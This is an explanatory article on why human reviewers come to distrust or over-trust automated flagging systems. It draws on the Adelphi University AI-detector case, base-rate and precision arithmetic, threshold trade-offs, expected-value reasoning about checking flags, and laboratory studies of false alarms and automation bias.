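# When human reviewers stop trusting an automated flagging system

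## How human review of automated flags works

Many organisations use software to find the few cases among many that may need attention, and have a person decide what to do about each one. A hospital monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate leaves a set range, and a nurse decides whether to go to the bed. A bank's software picks out payments that resemble money laundering, and an analyst decides whether to report them. The automated signal is called a flag, or alert, and the person who responds to it is the reviewer. The arrangement works only if reviewers trust flags enough to look at them, but not so much that they act without checking. Reviewers who have met many wrong flags may answer late, dismiss flags unread or stop looking. Others act on flags that a short check would have shown to be wrong.

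### A flag at Adelphi University

In November 2024 Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State, handed in an essay for a course on world civilisations. Newby, who has a diagnosis of autism, had worked on it with a tutor from the university's support programme. The professor, Micah Oelze, ran the essay through Turnitin, which checks student work for copying and AI-written text. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%.

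*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), the court decision that ended the dispute, describes what happened next. Oelze gave the essay a zero, met Newby, and that same day reported a violation to Michael LaCombe, the university's academic integrity officer. Besides the detector's score, Oelze gave another reason, according to Newsday, writing that the essay lacked the voice of Newby or of any college student. Newby denied using AI and sent LaCombe the results of two other detectors, both of which put the chance of AI writing at 0%. On December 3 LaCombe found a violation and ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion.

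The next day Oelze wrote to Newby, surprised that the process "defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again". The professor had assumed that the integrity office would "make their own decision", but LaCombe's notice from the office stated that Oelze had found Newby responsible. Newby appealed. The appeal went to LaCombe, who rejected it two days later, explaining that a group of faculty had reviewed the evidence and found it sufficient.

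Newby sued, and in January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. Marber held that Oelze's email had undermined the accusation and that LaCombe had not considered the two contrary detector results. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser its own code promised, and had let one person both decide the case and hear the appeal. The family told Newsday it had spent six figures on legal costs.

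Marber ruled on how the university reached its conclusion, not on who wrote the essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* incorrectly described the ruling as a finding that Newby had not used AI. This difficulty is common with flags. Even after a reviewer has acted, the affected person has objected, and an outside body has ruled on the procedure, there may be no agreed answer to whether the software was right.

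### Right and wrong flags

When it is known whether a case had the problem the system looks for, the case falls into one of four groups. A false alarm is a flag on a case without the problem, and a miss is a case with the problem that drew no flag. The other two groups are cases the system correctly flagged and cases it correctly left unflagged. Experimenters can fix the number of false alarms and misses in advance, so a laboratory task is a convenient illustration. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge for system failures. Most of the students had an automated aid that called out when it detected a failure. One group's aid raised many false alarms, and its output over 80 trials was as follows.

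| | Failure | No failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid raised an alert** | 40 hits | 32 false alarms |
| **Aid stayed silent** | 0 misses | 8 correct silences |

The base rate is the share of all cases that have the problem, here 40 of 80, or 50%. The false positive rate is the share of problem-free cases that get a flag, here 32 of 40, or 80%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which was 32 of 72, or 44%. The aid's precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct, here 40 of 72, or 56%. In most real settings, far fewer than half of cases have the problem, so precision can be very low even when the false positive rate is low.

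Precision doesn't measure whether a correct flag requires the reviewer to do anything. An actionable alert is one that is correct and also calls for the reviewer to act. Prescribing software may correctly warn that two drugs interact when the doctor chose the pair on purpose and is already monitoring the patient. That warning is correct but not actionable, so it is sensible for the doctor to dismiss it. A decision to dismiss a flag or act against it is called an override.

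### Trust, compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish between trusting an automated system and acting on its output, although in everyday speech a reviewer who ignores flags has "lost trust" in the system. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that the system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. This attitude rests on beliefs about how well the system works, and it shapes what the person intends to do, but other factors also affect what they actually do. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that people also depend on automation to reduce their workload or to avoid risk. Records of behaviour alone therefore cannot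 show what reviewers believe, since a reviewer might act on every flag while believing few of them because missing a case would be worse for them than wasting an hour.

The behaviour itself comes in two kinds, which match the two rows of the table. Compliance is acting when the system raises a flag, and reliance is assuming all is well when it doesn't. Lee and See use "reliance" for any dependence on automation, but the narrower meaning suits flagging systems better because a reviewer can respond quite differently to a flag and to the absence of one. Joachim Meyer, an engineering psychologist, suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, an experiment in which students only partly adjusted to how good a warning was and kept responding to worthless ones until the end. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer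 later built the distinction into a general account of how people respond to warnings.

If compliance and reliance were fully independent, false alarms would damage only compliance, and misses would damage only reliance. Dixon and colleagues tested this by comparing the group whose aid raised many false alarms with a group whose aid missed 32 of 40 failures but never raised a false alarm, a group with a perfect aid, and a group with no aid.

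Misses had the effect the simple theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid accepted every alert it gave, and reacted to true alerts in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). But they stopped assuming that no alert meant no failure. When the aid missed a failure, they went along with it only 5% of the time.

False alarms did more damage. Students whose aid gave false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, but took 1.69 seconds to respond, apparently because they checked the gauge first. This is a mild form of the cry-wolf effect, in which earlier false alarms weaken or slow people's response to flags. These students also tracked the target worse than the perfect-aid group while their aid was silent. They could have ignored the gauge until an alert came, because their aid never missed a failure and they knew which kind of error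 to expect. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable, and often so annoying, that people come to see the whole aid as error-prone.

The experiment had 32 students in four groups, too few to establish much about the size of these effects, but other research supports their direction. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied separately how often alerts were right and how often silence was right. Compliance depended only on the quality of the alerts. Reliance depended on both when measured by what participants did and how fast they did it, but not when measured by their stated confidence. The paper calls the two "separate, but related, forms of trust". When an organisation chooses how sensitive to make its software, false alarms therefore matter beyond the flags themselves, because they can also affect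 how much attention reviewers give during quiet periods.

Alert fatigue is a broader term than the cry-wolf effect. It means a lasting fall in appropriate responses to alerts, which people attribute to too many alerts or to irrelevant ones. It could occur even in a hospital ward where every alarm is technically correct, if few of them call for action.

### Distrust and automation bias

Human factors researchers use two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997) for mistakes in relying on automation: disuse, when people reject automation that would have helped them, and misuse, when they depend on it where they should not. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies these ideas to language models that audit code with scanning software, notes that false alarms are a frequent cause of disuse. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a system's output without enough checking, is a form of misuse. It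 produces errors of commission (following a wrong flag) and errors of omission (overlooking a problem because no flag appeared).

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured how often 120 senior medical students missed dangerous drugs and acted on false alerts. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients, and each patient's list contained one drug that was dangerous for that patient. With no software checking the orders, students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8%. In a third set of scenarios, the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and a false alert for a safe one. Students then missed the dangerous drug 78% of the time, far more often than with no software, and in 64% of scenarios they left out the safe drug because of the false alert. The researchers had told students always to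 consult a drug reference on the same screen, which would have exposed both errors.

These students had little chance to become cynical, because they each saw only a handful of alerts, in software that the researchers had described as highly accurate. A doctor who has dismissed thousands of prescribing warnings is in a different position, so the result is poor evidence of how experienced reviewers treat flags. It does show how strongly people can rely on a system before they have seen much reason to doubt it.

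The same reviewer can be sceptical of a system in some ways and trusting in others. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the students who had become slow to answer true alerts still agreed with 35% of the false ones, although some of them may have misread the gauge, which was deliberately hard to read. Lee and See point out that people can also trust one function of a system and not another. A doctor might click past every interaction warning and yet assume that an order which triggers no warning is safe, which combines low compliance with high reliance. This combination is somewhat unexpected given the laboratory findings, where false alarms reduced reliance as well. But the students could glance at a gauge, while a doctor with no time to check each order may have no alternative to relying on the software to catch problems.

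The Adelphi case may have been automation bias, but the record is ambiguous. Oelze gave reasons besides the score. LaCombe disregarded contrary evidence, which could reflect faith in Turnitin, deference to a colleague or a process in which the first report counted as the verdict.

### Why a person decides

One reason to have a person review a flag before anyone acts on it is to catch the software's errors. A professor can find out things that aren't in the text a classifier analyses, such as whether a student worked with a tutor. Another reason is to keep people responsible for the decision. A Turnitin spokeswoman told Newsday that the product is "designed to be one, but not the only, tool" for educators, and on that view the university is responsible for the judgement and takes the blame for a bad one. A reviewer who approves every flag unread serves only the second purpose, because the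 organisation can name someone responsible for each decision but the reviewer catches no errors.

The law is another reason to have people review flags. Adelphi lost partly because its own code required a meaningful opportunity to be heard, and New York courts annul disciplinary findings when a private university has not substantially followed its own rules. The European Union has gone further and written human oversight into its AI Act. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, at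 least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which it calls automation bias. It has no matching clause about reviewers who have stopped believing the flags. Its main safeguard is the power to override the system, which reviewers with alert fatigue already use too freely.

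The duty does not yet apply as of December 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set new dates. Its stated reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. Most high-risk systems already in use by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

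### Where distrust leaves a trace

Nobody can observe a reviewer's trust directly, so the evidence has to come from what people and organisations do. The closest evidence is how reviewers respond to flags, including how long a flag waits, whether anyone opens it, and how often reviewers override the system. An override rate means little until someone has judged which overrides were right, because good reviewers should dismiss false alarms.

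Appeals by the people flagged are another source of evidence. The appeal rate is the share of adverse decisions that the affected person contests, and the overturn rate is the share of contested decisions that are reversed. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes complaints upheld by the OIA, a body that reviews student complaints about universities, after AI detection software had flagged the students' work. In one case, the university had not properly considered the student's planning notes, and it found no misconduct when it looked again. Appeals mostly reveal flags that reviewers accepted too readily, because people harmed by a wrongly ignored flag don't know to complain about it. Appeals also depend on who can afford to persist, as the Newbys' legal bill suggests.

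The last trace is the organisation's decision to keep the tool, switch it off or replace it. In February 2026 Washington State University dropped Turnitin's AI detector but kept its plagiarism checker. Davis (2026) informed instructors of the change in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. Such a decision may not reflect the reviewers' views. A post on the university's faculty forum, *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, complained that the change came mid-semester without warning and that instructors lacked support in dealing with a great deal of unauthorised AI use.

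## Why most flags can be false and why ignoring them can be rational

### From base rate to precision

Nearly all of a system's flags can be false even when it catches most problem cases and wrongly flags few others. Suppose software screens 100,000 cases, of which 1 in 1,000 has the problem it looks for. It flags 90% of the cases with the problem (its detection rate) and 2% of the cases without the problem (its false positive rate). That means it flags 90 of the 100 problem cases and 1,998 of the other 99,900. The reviewer gets 2,088 flags, and only 4.3% of them are correct (the software's precision).

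The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for working back from a piece of evidence to its likely cause:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

When the problem is rare, almost every case could produce a false flag, so the false positive rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.2% leaves about 200 false flags and raises precision to 31%. Perfect detection would add only ten true flags and raise precision from 4.3% to 4.8%. The base rate matters as much as the false positive rate. If 1 case in 100 had the problem, the original software would reach 31% precision. An organisation that buys software because it worked well elsewhere may therefore get a much higher share of false flags if the problem is rarer among its own cases.

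People often overlook the base rate when they judge such figures, which psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a paper on software that looks for computer break-ins, Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

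Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day and has two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is therefore 2 in 100,000 records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, its false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it judged the records in groups of ten and had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would face about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers would log more records without a matching rise in intrusions.

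Those inputs were assumptions, but measured figures can be worse. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites data from one large organisation in which only about one in 10,000 daily alerts (0.01%) was linked to a true attack.

A low base rate can make most flags false, but it also makes an unflagged case very likely to be fine. In the worked example, 97,912 cases draw no flag, and only ten of them have the problem. A reviewer can safely assume that any one unflagged case is fine, even though the software misses one problem case in ten. This would be true of mediocre software too, since nearly all the cases were fine to begin with.

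### What moving the threshold trades away

Most flagging software gives each case a score and flags the cases that score above a threshold. Signal detection theory describes what happens when the scores of problem cases and problem-free cases overlap. In its standard version, the two sets of scores form bell curves of the same width, with the problem curve further to the right. The distance between the peaks in standard deviations, called d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the software tells the two kinds of case apart. The threshold is a vertical line through both curves. The share of the problem curve to the right of the line is the detection rate, and the share of the problem-free curve to the right is the false positive rate. Moving the line therefore raises both rates or lowers both.

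The software in the example has a d′ of about 3.3. Its threshold lies 2.05 standard deviations above the average problem-free case, which gives the 2% false positive rate, and 1.28 below the average problem case, which gives the 90% detection rate. If d′ stays the same and only the threshold moves, the same 100,000 cases produce these results:

| Threshold | Problem cases flagged | Problem cases missed | False flags | Precision |
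|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 99 | 1 | about 15,600 | 0.6% |
| **Middle** | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4.3% |
| **High** | 68 | 32 | about 200 | 25% |

The high threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.2%, but precision is 25%, less than the 31% above, because the software now flags fewer true cases as well. To reach 31% precision and still flag 90 of the 100 problem cases, the vendor would need better software, with a d′ of about 4.2. So a vendor who promises fewer false alarms may be offering an improved product or the old product with a higher threshold. Customers can tell which only if they also check how many problem cases the software misses.

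Each extra problem case takes more false flags to find than the last. Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 22 more problem cases, with about 80 false flags for each. Lowering it from middle to low finds nine more, with about 1,500 false flags for each. The exact figures are illustrative, because real scores may not follow bell curves, but the number of false flags per extra problem case usually rises as the threshold moves down into the range where most ordinary cases score.

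### When a flag is worth checking

Whether a flag with a 4.3% chance of being correct is worth checking depends on the cost of the check and the loss it might prevent. Under a simple expected-value rule, a check is worthwhile when precision multiplied by the loss avoided exceeds the cost of checking. The break-even precision is therefore the cost divided by the loss.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply this rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each lose an hour worth $10 when they run to the hillside, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, responding costs $60, a tenth of the $600 loss. The boy should cry wolf whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten cries might be false, so on these figures the villagers stopped responding to him too soon.

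Suppose that a check takes a reviewer ten minutes, and that the blame, extra paperwork and regret from missing a real case are as bad for the reviewer as losing 200 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile for the reviewer only if precision is above 10 ÷ 200, or 5%. At a precision of 4.3%, a check saves the reviewer 8.6 minutes on average but takes ten. Even a diligent reviewer who understands the system perfectly would do better to ignore the flags.

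The organisation has more to lose from a miss, since it also bears the lawsuit or the stolen money. If a miss is as bad for it as losing 2,000 minutes, its cut-off is 0.5%, and it should want someone to check every flag. Checking all 2,088 flags takes 348 hours and saves the equivalent of 300 hours for the reviewer and 3,000 for the organisation.

When precision is between 0.5% and 5%, it is rational for the reviewer to ignore flags and for the organisation to want them checked. Training reviewers to take flags seriously would not remove this conflict unless it changed the burden of a check or the consequences of a miss for them. If the organisation could shorten the check to one minute, the reviewer's cut-off would also fall to 0.5%. The organisation could also punish misses more heavily, but reviewers may then start acting on doubtful flags to be safe. That would shift the harm to people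 who are flagged, such as Orion Newby, whose losses neither calculation includes.

The rule needs adjusting where checks are unreliable. If a check reveals the problem only half the time, the reviewer's cut-off doubles to 10%. If many correct flags call for no action, the relevant figure is the share of flags that are actionable, which is lower than precision. Laboratory participants follow the rule only roughly, but it is a useful standard for judging their behaviour. Meyer similarly analysed ideal responses to warnings. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, summarises Meyer's conclusion that compliance should depend on how often flags are right, and not at all on how often the system is right not to flag.

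If reviewers respond to precision in this way, the best threshold changes. At the middle threshold, a reviewer with a 5% cut-off checks nothing, so none of the 90 flagged problem cases is found. At the high threshold, precision is 25%, and the same reviewer checks all 268 flags and finds 68 problem cases. The software and reviewer together therefore catch more problem cases at the high threshold, even though the software flags fewer of them. Sorkin and Woods (1985) made the general point in *Systems with Human Monitors* by modelling an automated monitor and its human operator as one detection system. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. In the model, this threshold was not the best for the pair, and taking the operator's workload into account could bring large gains.

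Roulston and Smith calculated how far lower compliance might raise the best threshold for issuing warnings. In one of their cases, acting on a warning costs 1% of the loss it could prevent, so the ordinary rule is to warn at a 1% chance. But they assumed that people comply less when warnings are issued on weak evidence. With a mild version of this effect, about 40% of people would act on warnings if the threshold were 1%, and about 79% if it were 30%. The best threshold was then around 30%, which cut the average cost by more than half.

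This large saving arose only when confident forecasts were fairly common. For rare events and people very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, and most flagging systems look for rare events. Roulston and Smith also chose their compliance formula for convenience, without measuring anyone's behaviour. The worked example gives a much more dramatic result because its reviewer stops abruptly at 5%. To know how much it would gain from a higher threshold, an organisation would have to measure how its reviewers respond as precision falls.

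### How reviewers learn to stop checking

New reviewers have to learn a system's precision from the flags they check. A Beta distribution is a convenient way to model their belief about it, using two numbers that work like counts of true and false flags. A reviewer who starts at Beta(8,2) expects 80% precision, as confidently as if they had already seen eight true flags and two false ones. Each true flag adds one to the first number, and each false flag adds one to the second.

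If this reviewer checks 50 flags and finds two true, the belief becomes Beta(10,50), and the expected precision falls from 80% to 10 ÷ 60, or about 17%. This is still well above the 4% the reviewer has seen, because the initial optimism still affects the estimate.

The reviewer should keep checking while expecting 17% of flags to be true, since the cut-off is 5%. If 4.3% of flags continue to be true, it takes about 1,090 checks, or 180 hours, for that expectation to drop below 5%. Under this model, then, a confident reviewer would not give up within days. A reviewer would give up quickly only if precision were lower, recent flags counted more heavily, or the initial belief were weaker. For example, a reviewer who also started out expecting 80%, but was only as confident as someone who had seen one flag, would expect 5.5% after the same 50 checks.

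A reviewer who stops checking flags also stops learning how accurate they are. Suppose the reviewer has checked 1,100 flags, found 47 true, and now expects 4.95% of flags to be true, just under the cut-off for checking. The vendor then improves the software and precision rises to 31%. Another 20 checks would probably find about six true flags, enough to raise the reviewer's estimate to 5.4% and make checking worthwhile again. But the reviewer has no reason to make those checks, and so continues to ignore flags that are now well worth reading.

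This trap catches only pessimists. A reviewer who thinks too highly of the system keeps checking, and the false flags correct the error. A reviewer who thinks too little of it gets no such correction, so unjustified distrust can outlast unjustified trust. (This assumes that reviewers check flags before acting on them. Someone who accepts flags unread learns nothing either.)

Reviewers who ignore flags can still find out whether the system has changed. An ignored flag that was correct may lead to visible harm. On a hospital ward this can happen within minutes, but in computer security the harm may appear months later, to a different team. Reviewers can also check a few flags from time to time. The expected-value rule for a single flag leaves out the benefit of learning from these checks, which is small for a reviewer about to change jobs but large for an organisation whose whole staff could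 learn from one sample.

### Why designers and managers choose low thresholds

Designers usually try to minimise misses, which Wiczorek and Meyer call the fail-safe approach in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*. As a result, most decision aids are prone to false alarms. Up to a point this is sensible, since a miss often does far more harm than an unnecessary check. But the people who set the threshold also tend to face the consequences of misses and not those of false alarms. A miss may leave a victim and a record that the system raised no flag, so it is easy to blame the vendor or the manager who chose the setting. A false alarm takes ten minutes of a reviewer's time, which the vendor doesn't pay for and the manager may not even record. A contract can make the problem worse by rewarding over-reporting.

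In the worked example, a vendor who moves from the middle threshold to the low one can advertise 99% detection instead of 90%. The customer gets about 13,600 extra flags, of which nine, or about 1 in 1,500, are true. Checking all the extra flags takes roughly 2,270 hours and prevents losses worth 300 hours, even at the high value the organisation puts on avoiding a miss. A manager could easily overlook this, because average precision at the low threshold is 0.6%, still above the organisation's 0.5% cut-off. That average includes the stronger flags that the software would have raised anyway.

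Legal disputes may add to the pressure to make systems more sensitive. Security Business Magazine's *Legal Brief* (2026), a column by a lawyer whose client faced a claim over an alleged alarm failure, describes the other side's expert witness. The expert had earlier written that false alarms were a plague on the industry, but played them down in court proceedings where the complaint was about a missed alarm. The lawyer is not neutral, and this is one case. Still, a company that expects claims over missed alarms, and few over wasted time, has reason to prefer a sensitive system.

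In 1990, Toronto's police began penalizing addresses for repeated false burglar alarms, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Each address was allowed three a year, and after a fourth the police would not respond to any alarm there for 365 days. This was a serious threat to jewellers and other shops whose insurers required an alarm. The police suspended service nearly 4,900 times in 1990, and alarm activations fell to 74,705 from a peak of 130,035 in 1988. Some of that drop may have come before the policy, and the figures don't include how many real burglaries went unanswered at suspended addresses. Still, they suggest that owners and installers could have prevented many false alarms earlier, when the burden fell on the police.

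Wiczorek and Meyer describe the fail-safe approach as usual practice but did not measure how vendors choose thresholds. The explanation based on blame and unpaid time is an inference from who bears which consequences.

### Unknown precision and unequal flags

To apply the expected-value rule, a reviewer must know the system's precision, but reviewers estimate it imperfectly even in good conditions. In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey gave 56 people a simulated chemical plant with alarms whose precision ranged from 10% to 90% across groups. Participants practised on 100 containers, hearing a sound after each wrong response, and then estimated how often the alarms were right. They overestimated precision when it was 10% and underestimated it when it was 70% or 90%. They responded to alarms more often when they thought the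 alarms were more precise, and their stated trust in the alarms did not explain this link.

If reviewers at work also overestimate low precision, some will check flags they would ignore under the rule, which suits the organisation. But few workplaces tell people at once whether each response was right, and in some, even checking a flag never establishes whether it was true. A professor who investigates an essay flagged as AI-written may never get an agreed answer about who wrote it, as in the Adelphi case. Such a professor can't count true and false flags, so the learning model above hardly applies. Opinions of the detector would then have to come from elsewhere, such as colleagues or the vendor's advertising.

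The loss from a miss also depends partly on perception. Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students search blurry images for a target with an aid that sometimes erred, and let them look again for a small penalty. They told some students that the task was cancer screening and others that it was sorting tissue, but the points at stake were the same. Among students whose aid was prone to false alarms, those who believed they were screening for cancer looked again more often. Reviewers in one department could therefore check a system's flags diligently while reviewers in another dismiss flags from the same system, even with the same precision and pay.

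Axelsson believed that most operators would have lost faith in a system completely by the time half its alarms were false, which is harder to reconcile with the rule. Under the rule, such alarms are worth checking unless the burden of a check is more than half the harm from a miss, which is rarely true of a computer intrusion. Axelsson was extrapolating from research on power stations, mills and ships, and noted that nobody had tested this in computer security. If operators do give up that early, either they bear very little of the loss themselves or something other than this calculation explains their behavior.

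A more serious weakness is that the rule, as applied so far, treats all flags as equally likely to be right. The 2,088 flags at the middle threshold include 268 that would also pass the high one. Those 268 contain 68 of the 90 true cases, a precision of 25%, while the other 1,820 contain only 22, a precision of 1.2%. Under the rule, a reviewer who can see the scores should check the 268 strong flags and skip the rest, but one who sees 2,088 identical warnings should skip them all. Hiding the scores therefore means missing 68 true cases. Showing them doesn't end the conflict with the organisation, which would still want someone to check the weaker flags because their 1.2% precision is above its cut-off of 0.5%.

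Repeated flags can also separate strong cases from weak ones. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the system useless, and proposes policies with a waiting time. Waiting can help because more evidence may arrive. In the worked example, a case flagged by two independent tests, each as accurate as the original software, would have a 67% chance of being a true one. But two flags from the same software are rarely independent. If an unusual feature of an innocent case triggers one flag, it will probably trigger another, which adds little evidence and takes another ten minutes to review.

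## Laboratory experiments on false alarms

In an experiment, the researchers decide which alarms are true, so they can compare people's responses with those that would have earned the most points. This is rarely possible in a workplace. People in these experiments usually ignored more alarms as precision fell, but many didn't respond to every alarm or to none, which is the best policy under the expected-value rule.

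### Matching responses to reliability

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the proportion of alarms they expected to be true, a behaviour called probability matching. The other 10% responded to either all the alarms or none.

Bliss (1993) describes the same study at greater length in a University of Central Florida dissertation, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*. The 138 students worked on one of two computer tasks while alarms interrupted them. 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true, and their urgency was low, medium or high. Urgency and the difficulty of the main task modestly affected how often, how fast and how accurately students responded.

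Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms loses points. Suppose 75% of alarms are true and a student answers 75% of them, with no way to tell which are true. The student is right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), but would be right 75% of the time by answering every alarm. When only 25% are true, a student who matches is again right 62.5% of the time and misses three-quarters of the real problems, while one who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. If one kind of error loses more points than the other, that can change whether it is better to answer every alarm or ignore them all, but answering only some never beats the better of those two.

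False alarms can also slow people's responses without stopping them. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, summarise a 1995 experiment by Getty and colleagues in which people mostly responded quickly when precision was 39% or higher, but slowly when it was 25%.

### Separating false alarms from misses

Dixon and Wickens (2006) studied whether false alarms and misses harm performance in different ways. Pilots flew a simulated drone through ten missions, searching for targets and watching gauges for system failures. An aid announced failures, but it gave some pilots five false alarms and missed five failures for others. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation that reviews this research, reports that false alarms were associated with worse monitoring of the gauges, and misses with worse performance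 on the other tasks. This would be expected if false alarms reduced only compliance and misses reduced only reliance.

But there were signs that false alarms affected reliance too. When Wickens, Dixon and two colleagues repeated part of the experiment with eye tracking, frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the gauges and less at their other work. Both experiments were too small to settle this. Dixon and colleagues therefore included far more errors in the gauge-watching experiment described earlier, and used a continuous measure of performance on the second task. They found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance.

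Students whose aid gave false alarms were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students who had no aid (a d′ of 2.04 against 3.03). Distrust of the aid may not fully explain this. The false-alarm-prone aid gave alerts on 72 of the 80 trials, compared with eight for the miss-prone aid, and Dixon and colleagues suggest that so many interruptions may themselves have disrupted attention.

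False alarms are not always the more harmful error. Schuler describes an experiment by Wickens and Colcombe (2007) in which student pilots did a tracking task while watching for air traffic conflicts. The pilots performed better when their warning system's errors were mostly false alarms than when they were split evenly between false alarms and misses.

### When people can check an alarm

Most reviewers can look into a flag before deciding what to do about it. Manzey and colleagues tested how much this matters in four experiments set in a simulated chemical plant. Software checked each container of product and showed a red or green light, and participants decided whether to send the container back for rework. Meanwhile, they had to order chemicals, which involved mental arithmetic. Participants earned two points for a correct decision about a container and lost two for a wrong one, and their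 points determined a cash bonus.

In every group, the software caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only the share of faulty containers, from 5% to 81%, which gave the five groups alarms with a precision of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants practised with feedback and then saw the software's true figures.

| Experiment | Participants | Time to check an alarm | Other tasks | Usual response at 10% precision |
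|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 56 | No check possible | One | Ignore |
| **2** | 80 | About 8 seconds | One | Check |
| **3** | 60 | About 14 seconds | One | Check |
| **4** | 60 | About 8 seconds | Two | Ignore |

The first experiment appears to use the same 56 people as the study by Wiczorek and Manzey described earlier, so the two are not independent evidence. By the second half, participants whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. Individuals differed widely at low precision, although the average response rates look like probability matching. Of the 35 people whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

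Ignoring alarms was a good strategy in this game when precision was below 50%, because it produced the largest number of correct decisions and left more time for ordering chemicals. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that people might have ignored fewer alarms if misses had had worse consequences than false alarms, as they usually do in real plants.

In the second experiment, participants could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty, but they couldn't order chemicals while they checked. People with low-precision alarms checked almost all of them. The researchers had expected few checks at 10% precision, where participants could be fairly sure an alarm was false, and the most at 50%, where an alarm leaves the most doubt. None of the 32 participants in the 10% and 30% groups ignored 90% or more of their alarms. These groups responded correctly to 98% and 95% of alarms,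 compared with 82% and 87% in the 70% and 90% groups, whose members often acted without checking.

Manzey and colleagues call this "over-checking", because participants spent so much time confirming that alarms were false. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that it was less wasteful than the term implies. In the group with 10% precision, 100 containers produced about 42 alarms. Ignoring every alarm would have made 90% of decisions correct, and checking raised that to 98%, a gain of about 13 points. But participants with 50% precision or less completed about 14 fewer chemical orders than those in the first experiment, which lost them about 21 points. Checking therefore led to a small net loss at 10% precision. At 30%, it gained about 47 points, well above the loss from uncompleted orders.

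Participants seemed to mind misses more than false alarms, although either error lost them two points. Those whose aid had 90% precision usually accepted a one-in-ten risk of reworking a good container, but those whose aid had 10% precision would not accept the same risk of letting a bad one through. The chemical-plant scenario may have made misses seem dangerous. Manzey and colleagues also suggest that people may feel worse about an error if they made it by going against the aid than by following it.

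In the third experiment, participants had to inspect pressure as well as temperature, which nearly doubled the time a check took. They checked slightly less often, but the pattern barely changed, and only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

Extra work had a larger effect in the fourth experiment, where participants also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. At 10% precision, participants now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90% of them. At 70%, participants went along with most alarms without checking, whereas in the second experiment they had mostly checked. The same workload could therefore lead reviewers to dismiss flags from a low-precision system and accept flags from a high-precision one without reading them. At 30% and 50% precision, checking remained the most common response, which preserved much of the benefit.

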